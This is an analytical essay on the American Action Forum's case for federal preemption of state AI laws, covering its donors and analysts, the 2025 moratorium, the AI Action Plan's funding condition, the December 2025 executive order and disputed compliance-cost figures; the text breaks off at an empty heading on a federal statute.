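# The American Action Forum's case for federal preemption of state AI laws

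## The American Action Forum and the dispute over who regulates AI

The American Action Forum (AAF) is a center-right policy institute in Washington, D.C., that publishes research on economic and regulatory policy. Since late 2024, its technology analysts have written about whether the federal government or the states should regulate artificial intelligence (AI). They lean toward a national framework, a federal statute that sets AI rules for the whole country and may preempt, or displace, state rules on the same matters.

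The dispute exists because the states acted first. Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law, and *Congress and State Lawmakers Are Racing to Keep Up With AI* (2026), by the law firm Goodwin, describes the states as taking the lead. Federal politicians have tried several times to limit state AI regulation. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, the Senate defeated a proposed ban on such regulation in July 2025. President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that December. In June 2026, a Republican and a Democrat in the House released a draft bill that *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) calls the latest attempt at preemption.

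### The institute, its money and its analysts

Republican strategists and former elected officials founded AAF in 2009, according to InfluenceWatch's *American Action Forum*, and it opened early the next year, when Democrats held the White House and both houses of Congress. AAF is a tax-exempt charity that does research. Its founders set up a sister organization at the same time, the American Action Network, which runs advertisements for Republican congressional candidates. Haley Barbour, a former chairman of the Republican National Committee, and Jeb Bush, a former governor of Florida, sat on the founding board. AAF's president is Douglas Holtz-Eakin, an economist who directed the Congressional Budget Office from 2003 to 2005 and advised John McCain's 2008 presidential campaign.

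AAF does not have to disclose its donors, but some are known because foundations and trade associations must list their grants in their tax filings. Grantable's *American Action Forum Inc*, a profile built from such filings, counts $4.9 million from 21 funders between 2020 and 2024. The American Action Network gave the most, $1.25 million, and the drug companies' trade association gave nearly as much. The Charles Koch Institute gave $250,000 in 2020, and the Hewlett Foundation, which also funds many liberal groups, gave $200,000 in 2023 and 2024.

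No AI developer appears among the 21. The wider technology and telecommunications sector gave small amounts: $75,000 from MyWireless.org, $40,000 from FWD.us (for immigration work) and $25,000 from the Verizon Foundation. AI companies could still be donors, because a gift made directly by a corporation would not appear in these filings. Impala's *AMERICAN ACTION FORUM INC* puts AAF's annual budget at around $3.7 million, while the recorded grants for 2024 total about $1.25 million. The sources of the other two thirds are not public.

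The American Action Forum (AAF) says it is independent of every political group. That is hard to reconcile with the fact that its largest known donor is a sister organization that campaigns for Republicans, though the two are legally separate. AAF also says that it takes no policy positions as an organization and that the views in its publications belong to the experts who wrote them. This second disclaimer matters more here because "AAF's case" is shorthand for what a few analysts have argued, and using it can credit an argument to the wrong person.

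Jeffrey Westling is the obvious candidate for such a mistake. He was AAF's Director of Technology and Innovation Policy in August 2024 but had left by November 5, 2025, when the International Center for Law & Economics announced in *ICLE Welcomes Four New Scholars* (2025) that he had joined as a senior scholar. AAF then advertised for a new director, and the listing came down in April 2026. Westling is a lawyer who worked at the Federal Communications Commission before joining AAF from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. His AAF biography, *Jeffrey Westling*, lists his research fields as telecommunications, online content policy and antitrust. Its closest reference to AI is "deep fake media", one of the subjects he speaks about on panels.

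AAF's main pieces on AI regulation carry the byline of Angela Luna, its Technology and Innovation Policy Analyst. Luna works specifically on AI policy, including copyright, privacy and transparency, according to American Action Forum's *Angela Luna*, and was previously a Google Public Policy Fellow for the Bipartisan Policy Center. Westling ran the program in which Luna's work appeared, which is a connection to the argument but does not make Westling its author.

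### What AAF has published on state AI laws

AAF's usual product is the "insight", a short article that opens with a bulleted summary and often goes out with a press release. Its staff also write primers, and Westling submitted written testimony to Congress and to state legislatures. Five pieces from late 2024 to mid-2025 bear on state AI laws:

- American Action Forum's *Primer*, by Luna, from the weeks between the November 2024 election and Trump's inauguration. Differing state rules are likely to add "costs and confusion", and the new administration must choose between a comprehensive federal law that preempts the states and a looser, sector-by-sector approach.
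- American Action Forum's *AI Policy in Transition*, from the same weeks. It presents the same choice, with the arguments of each camp, and names California and Colorado as states whose AI laws could raise compliance costs for companies nationwide.
- American Action Forum's *The Forthcoming Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, from about March 2025. Regulatory frameworks were among five themes that ran through the thousands of comments sent to the White House on its planned AI strategy.
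- American Action Forum's *Compendium of AAF Insights on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide to the institute's AI work that lists the three pieces above. States are "creating confusion and fragmentation", and the country needs a clear and consistent policy environment.
- American Action Forum's *The AI Action Plan*, by Luna, from shortly after the administration released that strategy on July 23, 2025. Congress should create a national framework that pairs light-touch regulation (few duties in advance, with rules added where specific harms appear) with targeted safeguards.

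Only the last of these makes a definite recommendation about how the country should regulate AI. The two pieces from the transition describe a decision for others to make, and they attribute most of the arguments for a national framework to its supporters. Luna does accept one premise outright in the *Primer*, that the mixture of state laws is costly and confusing, but also concedes there that a flexible approach could allow the industry to innovate and grow.

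The institute also keeps an AI Legislation Tracker, which sorts congressional bills into five categories. In late 2024 Luna used it to show federal lawmakers' priorities. Of the tracked bills, 49 percent aimed to mitigate harms, 19 percent concerned the government's own use of AI, and the rest covered research, adoption and workforce training. For state legislation, Luna relied on the National Conference of State Legislatures. AAF thus collected its own data on Congress, which had failed to pass a comprehensive law, but used other organizations' counts of state laws.

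### How federal law displaces state law

The Supremacy Clause of the Constitution makes federal law prevail over state law. The plainest way to use it is express preemption, in which Congress passes a statute barring states from regulating some matter. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 did this when it barred states from enforcing laws related to an airline's prices, routes or services. Congress wanted the market to settle those things and did not want states to regulate what the federal government had just deregulated. The R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* classifies the 2025 moratorium as express preemption because its text barred states from enforcing laws that specifically targeted AI.

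Field preemption does not require an express preemption clause in the statute. Courts infer it when federal regulation of a subject is so thorough that Congress must have meant to leave the states no room. Whether a state law survives can depend on how broadly a court defines the field. Nuclear safety is the standard example of a preempted field. In 1983 the Supreme Court held that Congress had reserved the radiological safety of reactors to the federal government, but it let California keep its halt on new reactors because the state had acted on economic grounds.

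Conflict preemption is narrower. It overrides a state law if nobody could obey both that law and federal law, or if the state law obstructs what Congress set out to do. The second test is broader than it may seem. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court blocked an injured driver's suit over a car without a driver's airbag, even though no federal rule forbade airbags. Regulators had deliberately let manufacturers choose among several kinds of restraint, and a judgment requiring airbags would have defeated that plan.

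Field and conflict preemption both require some existing federal law. Little of it covers AI, so state legislatures have been almost free to regulate it as they choose. This is also why Luna directs the argument in *The AI Action Plan* at Congress. An administration can repeal its own rules and pressure the states, but Luna thinks only Congress can establish a durable national framework.

Congress must also decide whether any such framework sets a floor, which states may exceed, or a ceiling, which they may not. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, cites the Clean Air Act as a floor. That is right for factories and power plants, whose emissions states may limit more strictly than the federal government does. For new cars, the act is closer to a ceiling. It bars states from setting their own emission standards, except that California may apply for a waiver and other states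 may then copy its rules. An AI law could likewise set a floor on some matters and a ceiling on others. The 2025 moratorium was an unusual ceiling because, as the Carnegie Endowment notes, it would have barred state rules without replacing them with federal ones.

The distinction matters for AAF's complaint because a floor, which any state may build on, gives little uniformity to a company that sells the same product in every state. A national framework removes the patchwork (the critics' word for many differing state laws on one product) only where it sets a ceiling. Luna wants Congress to avoid a patchwork but does not specify whether it should enact a floor or a ceiling. One can infer a ceiling on at least some matters, though Luna does not say so, and that would still leave the question of how high the ceiling should be.

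### Laws about AI and laws that happen to cover it

Most proposals for federal preemption would override AI-specific state laws, which single out AI systems, their developers or their users for special duties. Colorado's 2024 AI act, for example, imposes a duty of "reasonable care" to prevent algorithmic discrimination by high-risk systems, according to Loyola University Chicago's *Trump’s Executive Order Signals Federal Disruption for New State AI Laws*. These proposals would leave in place generally applicable laws, which apply whether or not anyone used AI. Under a state law against discrimination in hiring, for example, an employer who discriminates is liable whether a manager or a computer program turned the applicant away.

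Opponents of AI-specific laws emphasize this overlap. The International Center for Law & Economics, in *AI Regulation and the Case for a Federal Moratorium*, argues that algorithmic bias in hiring is simply discrimination, which civil rights law already addresses. The Reason Foundation, in *A moratorium on state laws targeting AI would safeguard innovation*, wants every level of government to enforce its existing laws and points out that the 2025 moratorium exempted generally applicable laws. Luna makes a milder version of the argument, saying that under the administration's plan, states could still address AI-related harm through their laws on fraud, deceptive practices and civil rights.

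The two kinds of law overlap, but they operate at different times. A discrimination statute mostly operates after the harm, once somebody has noticed it and can prove it, and a rejected applicant may never learn that software made the decision, let alone how. A duty of care applies to the developer earlier, before there is a plaintiff. It is fair to ask whether that justifies the cost, but the fact that discrimination is already illegal doesn't settle the question.

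The distinction between general laws and laws that target AI is not always clear. Illinois amended its Human Rights Act, a general civil rights statute, to prohibit employers from using AI in discriminatory ways, effective January 2026. The Act's underlying prohibition is general, but the amendment refers specifically to AI. A federal ban on laws that "target" AI might preempt the amendment and leave the rest of the statute in force, in which case Illinois employers would still be liable for much the same conduct.

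### The state laws at issue

Critics cite Colorado's act most often. It covers high-risk systems, roughly those that play a substantial part in decisions about jobs, loans, housing, insurance and the like, and it imposes duties on the companies that build these systems and those that use them. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, traces the bill to a bipartisan working group of legislators from nearly 30 states who wanted to coordinate their approaches. That origin complicates the act's use as the main example of a patchwork of state laws, although states whose legislators coordinate may still pass different laws. Governor Jared Polis suggested revisions soon after signing the act. In 2025 the legislature moved its start date from February to the end of June 2026, and it has since revised the act itself. The reasonable-care duty comes from the 2024 text, the version that existed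 when AAF's analysts were writing.

A newer group of laws covers frontier models, the most capable AI systems, which only a handful of companies can afford to train. These laws focus more on catastrophic accidents and misuse than on discrimination. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of the largest models. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*, they must produce safety frameworks, report incidents, set up internal governance and protect whistleblowers. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, also wrote SB 1047, a more demanding bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024.

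New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) wrote that July that the bill would require transparency and incident reports and bar companies from releasing models that pose certain risks. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois has since adopted a frontier-model law as well. The interest is bipartisan. In Michigan, Republican state representative Sarah Lightner introduced an AI safety and transparency bill in 2025.

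None of these frontier laws had been enacted when Luna's analysis of the Action Plan appeared in the summer of 2025. *AI Policy in Transition* singles out earlier California and Colorado laws for their compliance costs.

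## The argument from differing state laws to one national framework

Luna makes the fullest version of the argument in the American Action Forum's *The AI Action Plan*. Put as a series of steps, it runs:

1. States are introducing AI bills in large numbers, around 700 in 2024, with more to come.
2. Where state rules differ, companies pay more to comply and are less sure what the law requires.
3. Small businesses, almost all of which now use AI, are especially exposed to these costs.
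4. Companies that spend money on state requirements have less for research and development, which weakens the United States against China.
5. Law lags behind a fast-moving technology (the "pacing problem"), so heavy rules written early soon go out of date.
6. Congress should therefore pass a national framework that combines light-touch regulation with targeted safeguards.

Luna attributes the general case for a unified approach to its "supporters" but directly makes the points about small businesses and the pacing problem, as well as the recommendation to Congress.

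That recommendation combines two ideas that need separate support. The claims about differing rules are reasons to have one set of rules, while the pacing problem is a reason to have few rules. Someone could accept either idea without the other, since Congress could enact a single strict code and fifty legislatures could each regulate lightly. Much of the evidence that people offer for uniform rules is evidence for light ones.

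### Bills introduced and laws enacted

The count of 700 is about right. BSA (2024), a software trade group, also put the 2024 total at almost 700, and Levine (2025), in the Cato Institute paper *Opportunity Costs of State and Local AI Regulation*, put it at more than 600. Luna was also right to expect growth. Frazier and Thierer (2025), in *1,000 AI Bills*, reported that the 2025 total had reached 1,000 by early May, or nearly eight new bills a day, and took this as a reason for Congress to preempt state laws.

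Most bills fail, though, and many of those that pass place no requirements on AI companies. Levine reports that governors signed fewer than 100 of the 2024 bills. *The State of State Technology Policy* (2024), by NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, reports that states passed more than 100 AI laws that year. For 2025, Jared Hayden's *Patchwork or Consensus?* (2026) cites figures from the tracking firm MultiState showing that 136 of 1,136 bills became law and that 26 of those laws, or about one for every 44 bills, directly regulated AI companies. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) narrowed the count before any votes took place. It excluded hundreds of bills that mention AI in passing, update criminal codes or set up task forces, which left 210 bills in 42 states that could affect private companies.

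Hayden's review for the conservative Institute for Family Studies covers 276 state laws enacted from 2023 to 2025. Only 33 of them (12 percent), from 12 states, put specific duties on the companies that develop or deploy AI. Many of the others are budgets that fund university courses, laws that create committees to study AI in government, or laws against deepfakes, which mostly punish the person who makes or spreads one.

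These smaller numbers weaken the premise less than Hayden suggests. The count of 33 laws depends on which kinds of law are included, and the same review lists 69 consumer-protection laws in 28 states. The pace is also picking up. If MultiState's 26 and Hayden's 33 rest on the same test, nearly four fifths of the binding laws came in 2025 alone. BSA cites the precedent of data legislation, where all 50 states passed breach-notification laws between 2002 and 2018, and 20 passed comprehensive privacy laws between 2018 and 2024. A company that sells nationwide can hardly ignore California, however few other states follow it. The number of bills is a poor measure of companies' current obligations, but it does indicate where legislatures are heading.

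### What the 17 percent measures

Luna's argument about cost relies on one figure from an unnamed study, which showed that compliance could make up 17 percent of the total cost of building an AI system. The study is almost certainly *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021), prepared for the European Commission. The App Association (2025), a trade group, uses nearly the same words as Luna, but credits an "EU-funded study" and gives the figure as 17.22 percent. It also limits the figure to AI systems "subject to regulation", which Luna does not.

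The number comes from Renda and colleagues' estimate of the cost of the EU's AI Act as the Commission first proposed it in April 2021, so it does not measure the cost of any American law. They estimated how much time it would take to meet each of five new requirements (on training data, record-keeping, provision of information, human oversight, and robustness and accuracy) and used those times to calculate the cost.

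The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, misused the result almost at once. It applied the 17 percent to all AI spending in Europe and concluded that the act would cost more than €30 billion by 2025. The Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), which led the original study, corrected this in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021). The main costs fall only on high-risk systems, which the researchers had assumed to be 10 percent of all AI systems. Even for those systems, a company would pay the full 17 percent only if it did not already meet any of the requirements. A developer that already tests its product for accuracy, for example, would pay less. CEPS added that the final act might cost more or less than the proposal.

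Luna hedges with "could" but still applies an estimate for high-risk systems to AI systems in general, one of the errors CEPS had corrected four years earlier. Later writers dropped even more of the context. Fortune's *America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (2026) presents the figure as "industry estimates" of what compliance adds to AI expenses, without mentioning Europe.

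The percentage does not apply to the largest models either. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated the cost of meeting the duties that the European Parliament wanted to impose on general-purpose models, the kind that underlie chatbots. Even assuming San Francisco salaries, five full-time staff for three months and a failed first evaluation, it put the cost at only 0.07 to 1.34 percent of the cost of building the model.

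Suppose, all the same, that the 17 percent is right and a system costs $1 million to build. Complying with one set of rules then costs $170,000. The complaint about a patchwork concerns what happens when a second state passes a law. If its duties are identical, the company reuses its paperwork and pays almost nothing more. If a tenth of the work is new, the second state adds $17,000. If none of the work carries over, it adds another $170,000, and if the two laws conflict outright, the company may have to build two versions or leave one of the markets. Over the 12 states in Hayden's count, a tenth of new work per state brings the total to $357,000, while no overlap brings it to $2.04 million. (Few products would fall under the laws of all 12, because some cover chatbots and others cover hiring or insurance.)

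The 17 percent figure can't be used to choose between those totals, because Renda and colleagues estimated the cost of one law in one market. It also measures a cost that would remain under a national framework, since a federal statute with the same five requirements would still cost the company $170,000. Replacing 12 laws with one would save the company $187,000 if the laws mostly overlap and $1.87 million if they don't overlap at all. Congress could save it the original $170,000 only by requiring less, which is a question of how strict the rules should be.

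The Fortune article gives the example of a hiring tool that must meet California's requirements for record-keeping and anti-bias testing, Colorado's for impact assessments (under the 2024 act) and New York City's for an independent bias audit. These duties don't conflict, so one company can meet all three, and some of its testing for California might also serve for Colorado. The article's better point is that if each jurisdiction defines a "high-risk system" differently, the company must pay a lawyer to find out which duties apply before it does any of the work.

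AEI's *How much might AI legislation cost in the US* examines California's regulations on automated decision-making. The state's assessment assumed that each business would need 240 to 360 hours of a programmer's time in the first year at $91.14 an hour, or between $21,874 and $32,810, though AEI finds the basis for the hours rather opaque. A proper test of the patchwork claim would require similar estimates for several states, minus the work that carries over between them. Luna has no such estimate. The App Association, quoted by S&P Global, concedes that the full economic impact "remains uncertain".

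### The products that nobody builds

Levine, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, argues that regulation's opportunity cost, meaning what people give up by choosing one course over another, is a larger loss than what companies spend on compliance. Levine says the short-run cost is administration plus the output that companies forgo, while the long-run loss is products that never appear, such as a treatment that a company would have developed under looser rules.

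Levine makes this case from existing research and does not estimate the opportunity cost of any state law. The paper cites projections by Goldman Sachs and others that AI could raise world GDP by 2 to 10 percent within a few years, but it does not estimate how much of that gain state laws put at risk. Levine also does not weigh the harms that a rule prevents against the benefits that it delays. A full account of opportunity cost would need both, because a state that declines to regulate gives up the protection a rule would provide.

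The paper's main evidence that heavy rules do damage is the gap between American and European technology companies. The seven largest American firms are worth 20 times as much as the seven largest European ones, and in 2023 venture capitalists invested 165 percent more in American startups than in European ones. Levine blames European regulation, including the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the AI Act. That can't be the whole explanation, since Apple, Microsoft and Google were already very large long before the EU began enforcing the GDPR in 2018. Both laws also apply across the whole EU, so Europe's rules are strict but largely uniform. Even if Levine is right about the cause, the comparison supports light regulation but doesn't support the claim that differing rules are the problem.

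Levine's advice fits this reading because it is addressed to state and local lawmakers. Levine recommends that they check what existing law already covers and try regulatory sandboxes, which relax some rules for companies testing new products. Levine notes that Congress could preempt conflicting state laws on AI audits, but urges states to show restraint rather than arguing for federal preemption.

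### Small firms and China

The reasoning behind the small-business premise is sound, because many compliance costs are the same for a company of ten people as for one of ten thousand. The proposed AI Act required providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. CEPS estimated that a firm without one would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set it up and €71,400 a year to maintain it, which would be a minor expense for a large company. Levine adds that big firms can use lobbyists to shape the rules and lawyers to deal with them, and says this happened with the GDPR in Europe.

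Luna's version, however, blurs the distinction between using AI and building it. It starts with small businesses that use AI for marketing or finance, then cites a figure for the cost of building an AI system. A bakery that writes advertisements with a chatbot does not pay to build the chatbot. The bakery could still lose out if the developer raised prices or withdrew from the state. Luna may mean this by "reduced access to tools", but gives no example.

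Jordan Crenshaw of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce reports that 65 percent of small businesses are concerned about the costs of conflicting state and local AI laws and that a third may scale back. According to CIO Dive, the 65 percent was up 14 points from a 2024 poll, and the question covered state laws on privacy and technology as well as AI. The Chamber is a business lobby, and its figures measure owners' fears rather than what they have paid.

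The premise about China is in tension with the one about small firms. Compliance is hardest for companies with small budgets, but the companies competing with China's best laboratories have enormous budgets, and The Future Society's estimate suggests that even fairly demanding rules would cost them little. One could reply that national strength depends on how widely businesses adopt AI as well as on who has the best model. Levine takes something like this view and calls slower adoption the greatest threat from regulation. This reply is reasonable, but it needs evidence that state laws have slowed adoption, and Luna provides none.

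### Rules that go stale

Few people dispute that AI changes faster than statutes do, and Levine says this pacing problem affects federal action as well as state action. This is a difficulty for AAF's argument. If anything, a federal law that preempts the states makes an outdated rule harder to escape, because no state can correct it. Colorado has already revised its AI act, while Congress has yet to pass a comprehensive one.

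Luna's answer is a light-touch framework, which would impose few rules in advance and so have few that could become outdated. That works as long as someone adds rules once a harm appears. If only Congress may add them, the country depends on the legislature whose slowness created the dispute. A framework could avoid this by letting an agency update the rules, or by letting states act where Congress has not. Luna does not discuss either option.

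### States as laboratories

Luna fairly presents the main objection to preemption, which is that states can act as "laboratories of democracy", a phrase that goes back to a 1932 opinion by Justice Louis Brandeis. They can fit protections to local needs and try policies that other states or Congress may later adopt. The Center for American Progress also argues that state experiments can inform federal legislation. Brookings' *States are legislating AI but a moratorium could stall their progress* goes further, arguing that even bills that fail or are vetoed are useful because they show the limits of an approach.

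Levine replies, under the heading "States as Mad Scientists", that a laboratory is supposed to contain its experiments, but a state's rule for software sold nationwide has effects beyond that state. Companies tend to build for the largest markets, so California's choices affect people in small states who never voted for them, a pattern known as the "Sacramento Effect". Levine also doubts that state governments have enough technical staff to enforce the laws they pass. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, objects to 50 laboratories all trying to "reinvent the wheel".

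Yet Levine's own paper includes useful state experiments. Levine praises Utah's AI law, which clarifies how existing rules apply and lets companies seek temporary relief from them, and offers Utah's sandbox for legal services as a template for other states. A federal preemption law broad enough to block future laws like Colorado's could also block future experiments like Utah's.

Other defenders of the states deny that there is much of a patchwork to fix. The ACLU (2026), working with researchers at Brown University, computationally analyzed 1,804 state and federal bills and reported that drafters often borrow and refine language from other bills. Hayden sees an emerging consensus on transparency, safety and accountability, but acknowledges that the laws do not all share the same definitions. The case for convergence is strongest for frontier models, since New York moved its law toward California's.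 The two laws still set different deadlines for reporting a safety incident, 72 hours in New York and generally 15 days in California. But a company can satisfy both by reporting within 72 hours, so the second law adds little cost.

The R Street Institute's *AI Policy Contagion* treats the same copying as the problem. If Colorado's approach was a mistake, its spread to other states makes matters worse, and legislators who copy a law before it takes effect have no results to learn from. This is a fair criticism of the idea that states serve as policy laboratories. But the more states copy one another, the less their laws differ, and the less extra compliance cost a uniform federal law would remove. The remaining objections are to the content of the rules and to the strictest large state in effect setting them for everyone.

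### Which safeguards?

The recommendation to Congress depends heavily on "targeted safeguards", but Luna says little about what they would be. The first step, according to Luna, is to identify where the country most needs them. Luna mentions hiring, lending and criminal justice only as examples of what a risk-based framework might cover. That framework is one of three models Luna lists as under discussion, along with national standards and a light-touch approach, which Luna calls "promising". Luna does not say who would enforce the safeguards or how much evidence of harm should trigger one.

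The examples still complicate the argument. Colorado's act, which AAF had cited for its compliance costs, covers both hiring and lending. If Congress adopted a safeguard for AI in hiring, it would have to choose, as Colorado did, between imposing duties before anyone is harmed and imposing liability afterwards.

Luna's piece does not mention catastrophic risk, such as an AI system that helps someone build a biological weapon or that escapes its developers' control, though legislators in California and New York had already taken up the subject. Luna wants safeguards "where risks are clear". That test is workable for a biased hiring tool, because evidence of bias builds up as more people apply. But the risk of an unprecedented disaster might not become clear until the disaster happens. A member of Congress who accepted Luna's whole argument would still not know whether to copy California's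 frontier law, override it or leave it alone.

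## AAF's view of the moratorium and other ways to override state laws

Since May 2025, federal politicians have tried to override state AI laws in four ways: a moratorium (a ban on states enforcing such laws for a fixed period), a funding condition (which requires a state to drop a policy to get certain federal money), an executive order, and a statute that would replace state rules with federal ones. AAF's analysts have written about the funding condition and one draft of the statute. They appear to have published nothing on the moratorium or the order, so readers can easily mistake the opinions of AAF's allies for its own.

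### The 2025 moratorium

The moratorium began as section 43201 of the House budget bill. The Consumer Choice Center's *A federal regulatory moratorium on state AI rules*, which supports the idea, quotes the main provision: for ten years, no state or locality could enforce any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. This included laws already on the books. According to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate*, before the vote the House limited the moratorium to AI "entered into interstate commerce" and exempted state laws that carry criminal penalties. The first change excluded very little, since companies sell almost every AI product across state lines. The bill also exempted laws that make AI easier to deploy and general laws that treat AI like any other technology. The House passed the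 bill on May 22 by 215 votes to 214.

This version would have bound the states directly. Congress may not tell a state legislature what to enact, and in *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018) the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that stopped states from legalizing sports betting. But the Court distinguished that law from statutes like the Airline Deregulation Act, which are worded as orders to states but in effect give companies a right to operate free of certain state rules. A court would probably have read the moratorium the same way, though this is uncertain because airlines remained subject to some federal rules and the moratorium included none.

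Senate Republicans were using budget reconciliation, which lets a bill pass by simple majority but only if its provisions affect federal spending or revenue. A ban on state AI laws alone affects neither, so Senator Ted Cruz's committee rewrote the moratorium as a condition on money from BEAD, a $42.5 billion broadband program. IAPP's *How proposed AI enforcement moratorium cuts into US state-level powers* reports that the Senate's parliamentarian asked whether a state that kept its AI laws would lose access to the whole fund or only to a new $500 million. Divided evenly among the states, the $500 million comes to $10 million each, which California could easily have refused, while the whole fund comes to $850 million each.

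According to LawAI, a think tank that studies AI law, supporters renamed the ban a "temporary pause" and cut it to five years. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, agreed to the five-year version and then turned against it. She warned that it could weaken protections for children and creators, and wanted federal laws on children's online safety and privacy in place first, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center (2025). On July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to strike the provision. That margin overstates the opposition, since Cruz also voted to strike it and soon pledged to bring the proposal back. The Center for American Progress, which opposed the moratorium, attributes the defeat to the way its drafters had to fit it to the reconciliation rules, and does not think nearly all senators object to overriding state AI laws.

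No known AAF publication from May to July 2025 addresses the moratorium. AAF's compendium of AI work lists nothing on it, but the compendium also omits Luna's article on the Action Plan, so AAF may have compiled it before the House voted. AAF's newsletter, the *Daily Dish*, could have mentioned the moratorium in passing. Luna's article came out within weeks of the Senate vote but never mentions the moratorium by name.

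AAF's other work does not show whether it supported the moratorium. Before the moratorium, Luna treated the choice between a national framework and state rules as open in the AAF article on Trump's second term. Luna later recommended a national framework with targeted safeguards, but the moratorium contained no safeguards. Someone with those views might have backed the moratorium as a stopgap or opposed it because it included no federal rules.

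### The Action Plan's funding condition

Three weeks after the Senate vote, the administration again proposed using federal money, this time by limiting AI-related funding for states with restrictive AI laws. The proposal was part of its AI Action Plan, released on July 23. The plan, as reproduced by CNAS (2025), a national security think tank, lists "policy goals for near-term execution by the Federal government". It instructs agencies but imposes no duty on any state.

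The Carnegie Endowment describes the plan as endorsing a more limited version of preemption. Luna writes more precisely in the American Action Forum analysis that the plan "does not explicitly call for federal preemption" and leaves that decision to Congress. A state that gives up the money keeps its law, and companies there must still obey it. Luna also quotes the plan's promise not to interfere with "prudent laws that are not unduly restrictive to innovation", but neither Luna nor the quoted passage explains how an agency would recognize a prudent law.

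Luna calls the plan a step in the right direction because it identifies priorities and favors repealing or reforming laws that hinder AI. Luna explains the purpose of the funding condition but does not endorse it, and raises a constitutional doubt about it. Congress may attach conditions to federal money, but a court can find them coercive if they are so punitive that states have no real choice. Luna cites *National Federation of Independent Business v. Sebelius* (2012) as an example.

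That case concerned the Affordable Care Act, which required states to extend Medicaid, the health program for people on low incomes, to millions more adults. A state that refused could lose all its federal Medicaid money, including funding for existing patients. Chief Justice John Roberts called this "a gun to the head" because the money came to more than 10 percent of an average state's budget. He contrasted it with *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), in which the Court let Congress withhold 5 percent of a state's highway funds if its drinking age was below 21. South Dakota stood to lose less than half of 1 percent of its budget. The Court did not say where between these figures coercion begins. *Dole* also requires Congress to state a condition clearly and to relate it to the purpose of the money.

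Relative to a large state's budget, AI funding looks much more like the highway money. California's share of the broadband program is about $1.9 billion, spread over several years, and the state's budget exceeds $300 billion a year. Losing the whole share would cost California about 0.6 percent of one year's budget. A small rural state such as West Virginia is more exposed, because its share, about $1.2 billion, equals several percent of what the state spends in a year. Grants specifically for AI are much smaller in both states.

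The timing and purpose of a funding condition may matter more than the amount of money at stake. The Daily Signal, a conservative news site, objected that the Senate's moratorium would let the Commerce Department take back broadband money and release it on new terms, and asked whether a state's consent would then be "truly voluntary". Courts are wary of conditions imposed after a state has accepted the money. A law on AI in hiring also seems to have little to do with laying cable in rural counties, and would be more closely related to a grant for AI research.

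If the sum is small enough for the condition to be lawful under the Medicaid ruling, a state that values its AI law can usually afford to refuse the money, so the condition is likely to be weak.

Luna does not mention that the Medicaid case was about the power of Congress. The Action Plan faces a further difficulty because it relies on executive agencies, which may attach only the funding conditions that Congress has authorized. In 2018 a federal appeals court ruled that the first Trump administration could not withhold grants from "sanctuary" cities, which limit their help with immigration enforcement, because Congress had never approved that condition. This supports Luna's wider claim that the plan will have little effect until Congress acts.

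### The December 2025 order

Jung reports that Trump wrote in November 2025 that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" for AI. On December 11, Trump signed an executive order on state AI laws. According to ZwillGen (2025), a law firm, the order relies on lawsuits by the Justice Department, conditions on federal funding, and claims by federal agencies that their own authority preempts state law. The order gave the Commerce Department until March 2026 to list the state laws it considered onerous. ZwillGen expected that list to include requirements for bias testing, impact assessments and transparency. Child-safety laws were exempt from the effort.

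None of this displaces state laws by itself, and they stay in force until a court or Congress overrides them. As LawAI explains, a president generally cannot preempt state law by decree, and the order does not purport to.

An AI Litigation Task Force is responsible for the lawsuits. According to the Center for American Progress, a critic of the order, the task force's case seems to rest mainly on an argument about the dormant Commerce Clause that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had made that September. Under this doctrine, courts infer from Congress's constitutional power over interstate commerce that states may not discriminate against such commerce or burden it excessively, even where Congress has passed no law.

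Recent precedent makes that case hard to win. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a California law against selling pork from closely confined pigs, although nearly all the affected farms were in other states. The law's large effect outside California was not enough to invalidate it. California's AI laws also apply to the state's own companies, which include many of the biggest developers, so the task force would struggle to argue that California is protecting local business. A court might still find that a particular law burdens commerce too heavily, but that ruling would strike down the law without creating a national rule.

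The order's funding provisions cover discretionary grants across all federal departments, which goes further than the Action Plan, but they raise the same question of what Congress has authorized. Agencies' preemption claims are easy to reverse. According to ZwillGen, the order treats state laws against algorithmic discrimination as forcing AI systems to alter "truthful outputs", which would be a deceptive practice under federal trade law. The Federal Trade Commission had warned companies in earlier guidance that biased algorithms could make them liable, and a later commission could return to that view.

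The order has not stopped states from regulating AI. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that they were increasingly doing so. The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal move toward preemption since the order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

AAF has no known article on the order either. Its closest comment is from mid-2026. *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* observes that the Biden and Trump administrations both relied mainly on orders and guidance that "can shift with each election cycle", and concludes that such policies are proving insufficient for the most advanced AI. Its example is the White House's use of export-control law to make Anthropic suspend foreign users' access to its Mythos and Fable 5 models over cybersecurity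 concerns. Anthropic withdrew the models from everyone to avoid the risk of noncompliance. The article criticizes governing AI by improvised executive action, but that is not a position on suing states or cutting their grants.

### A federal statute

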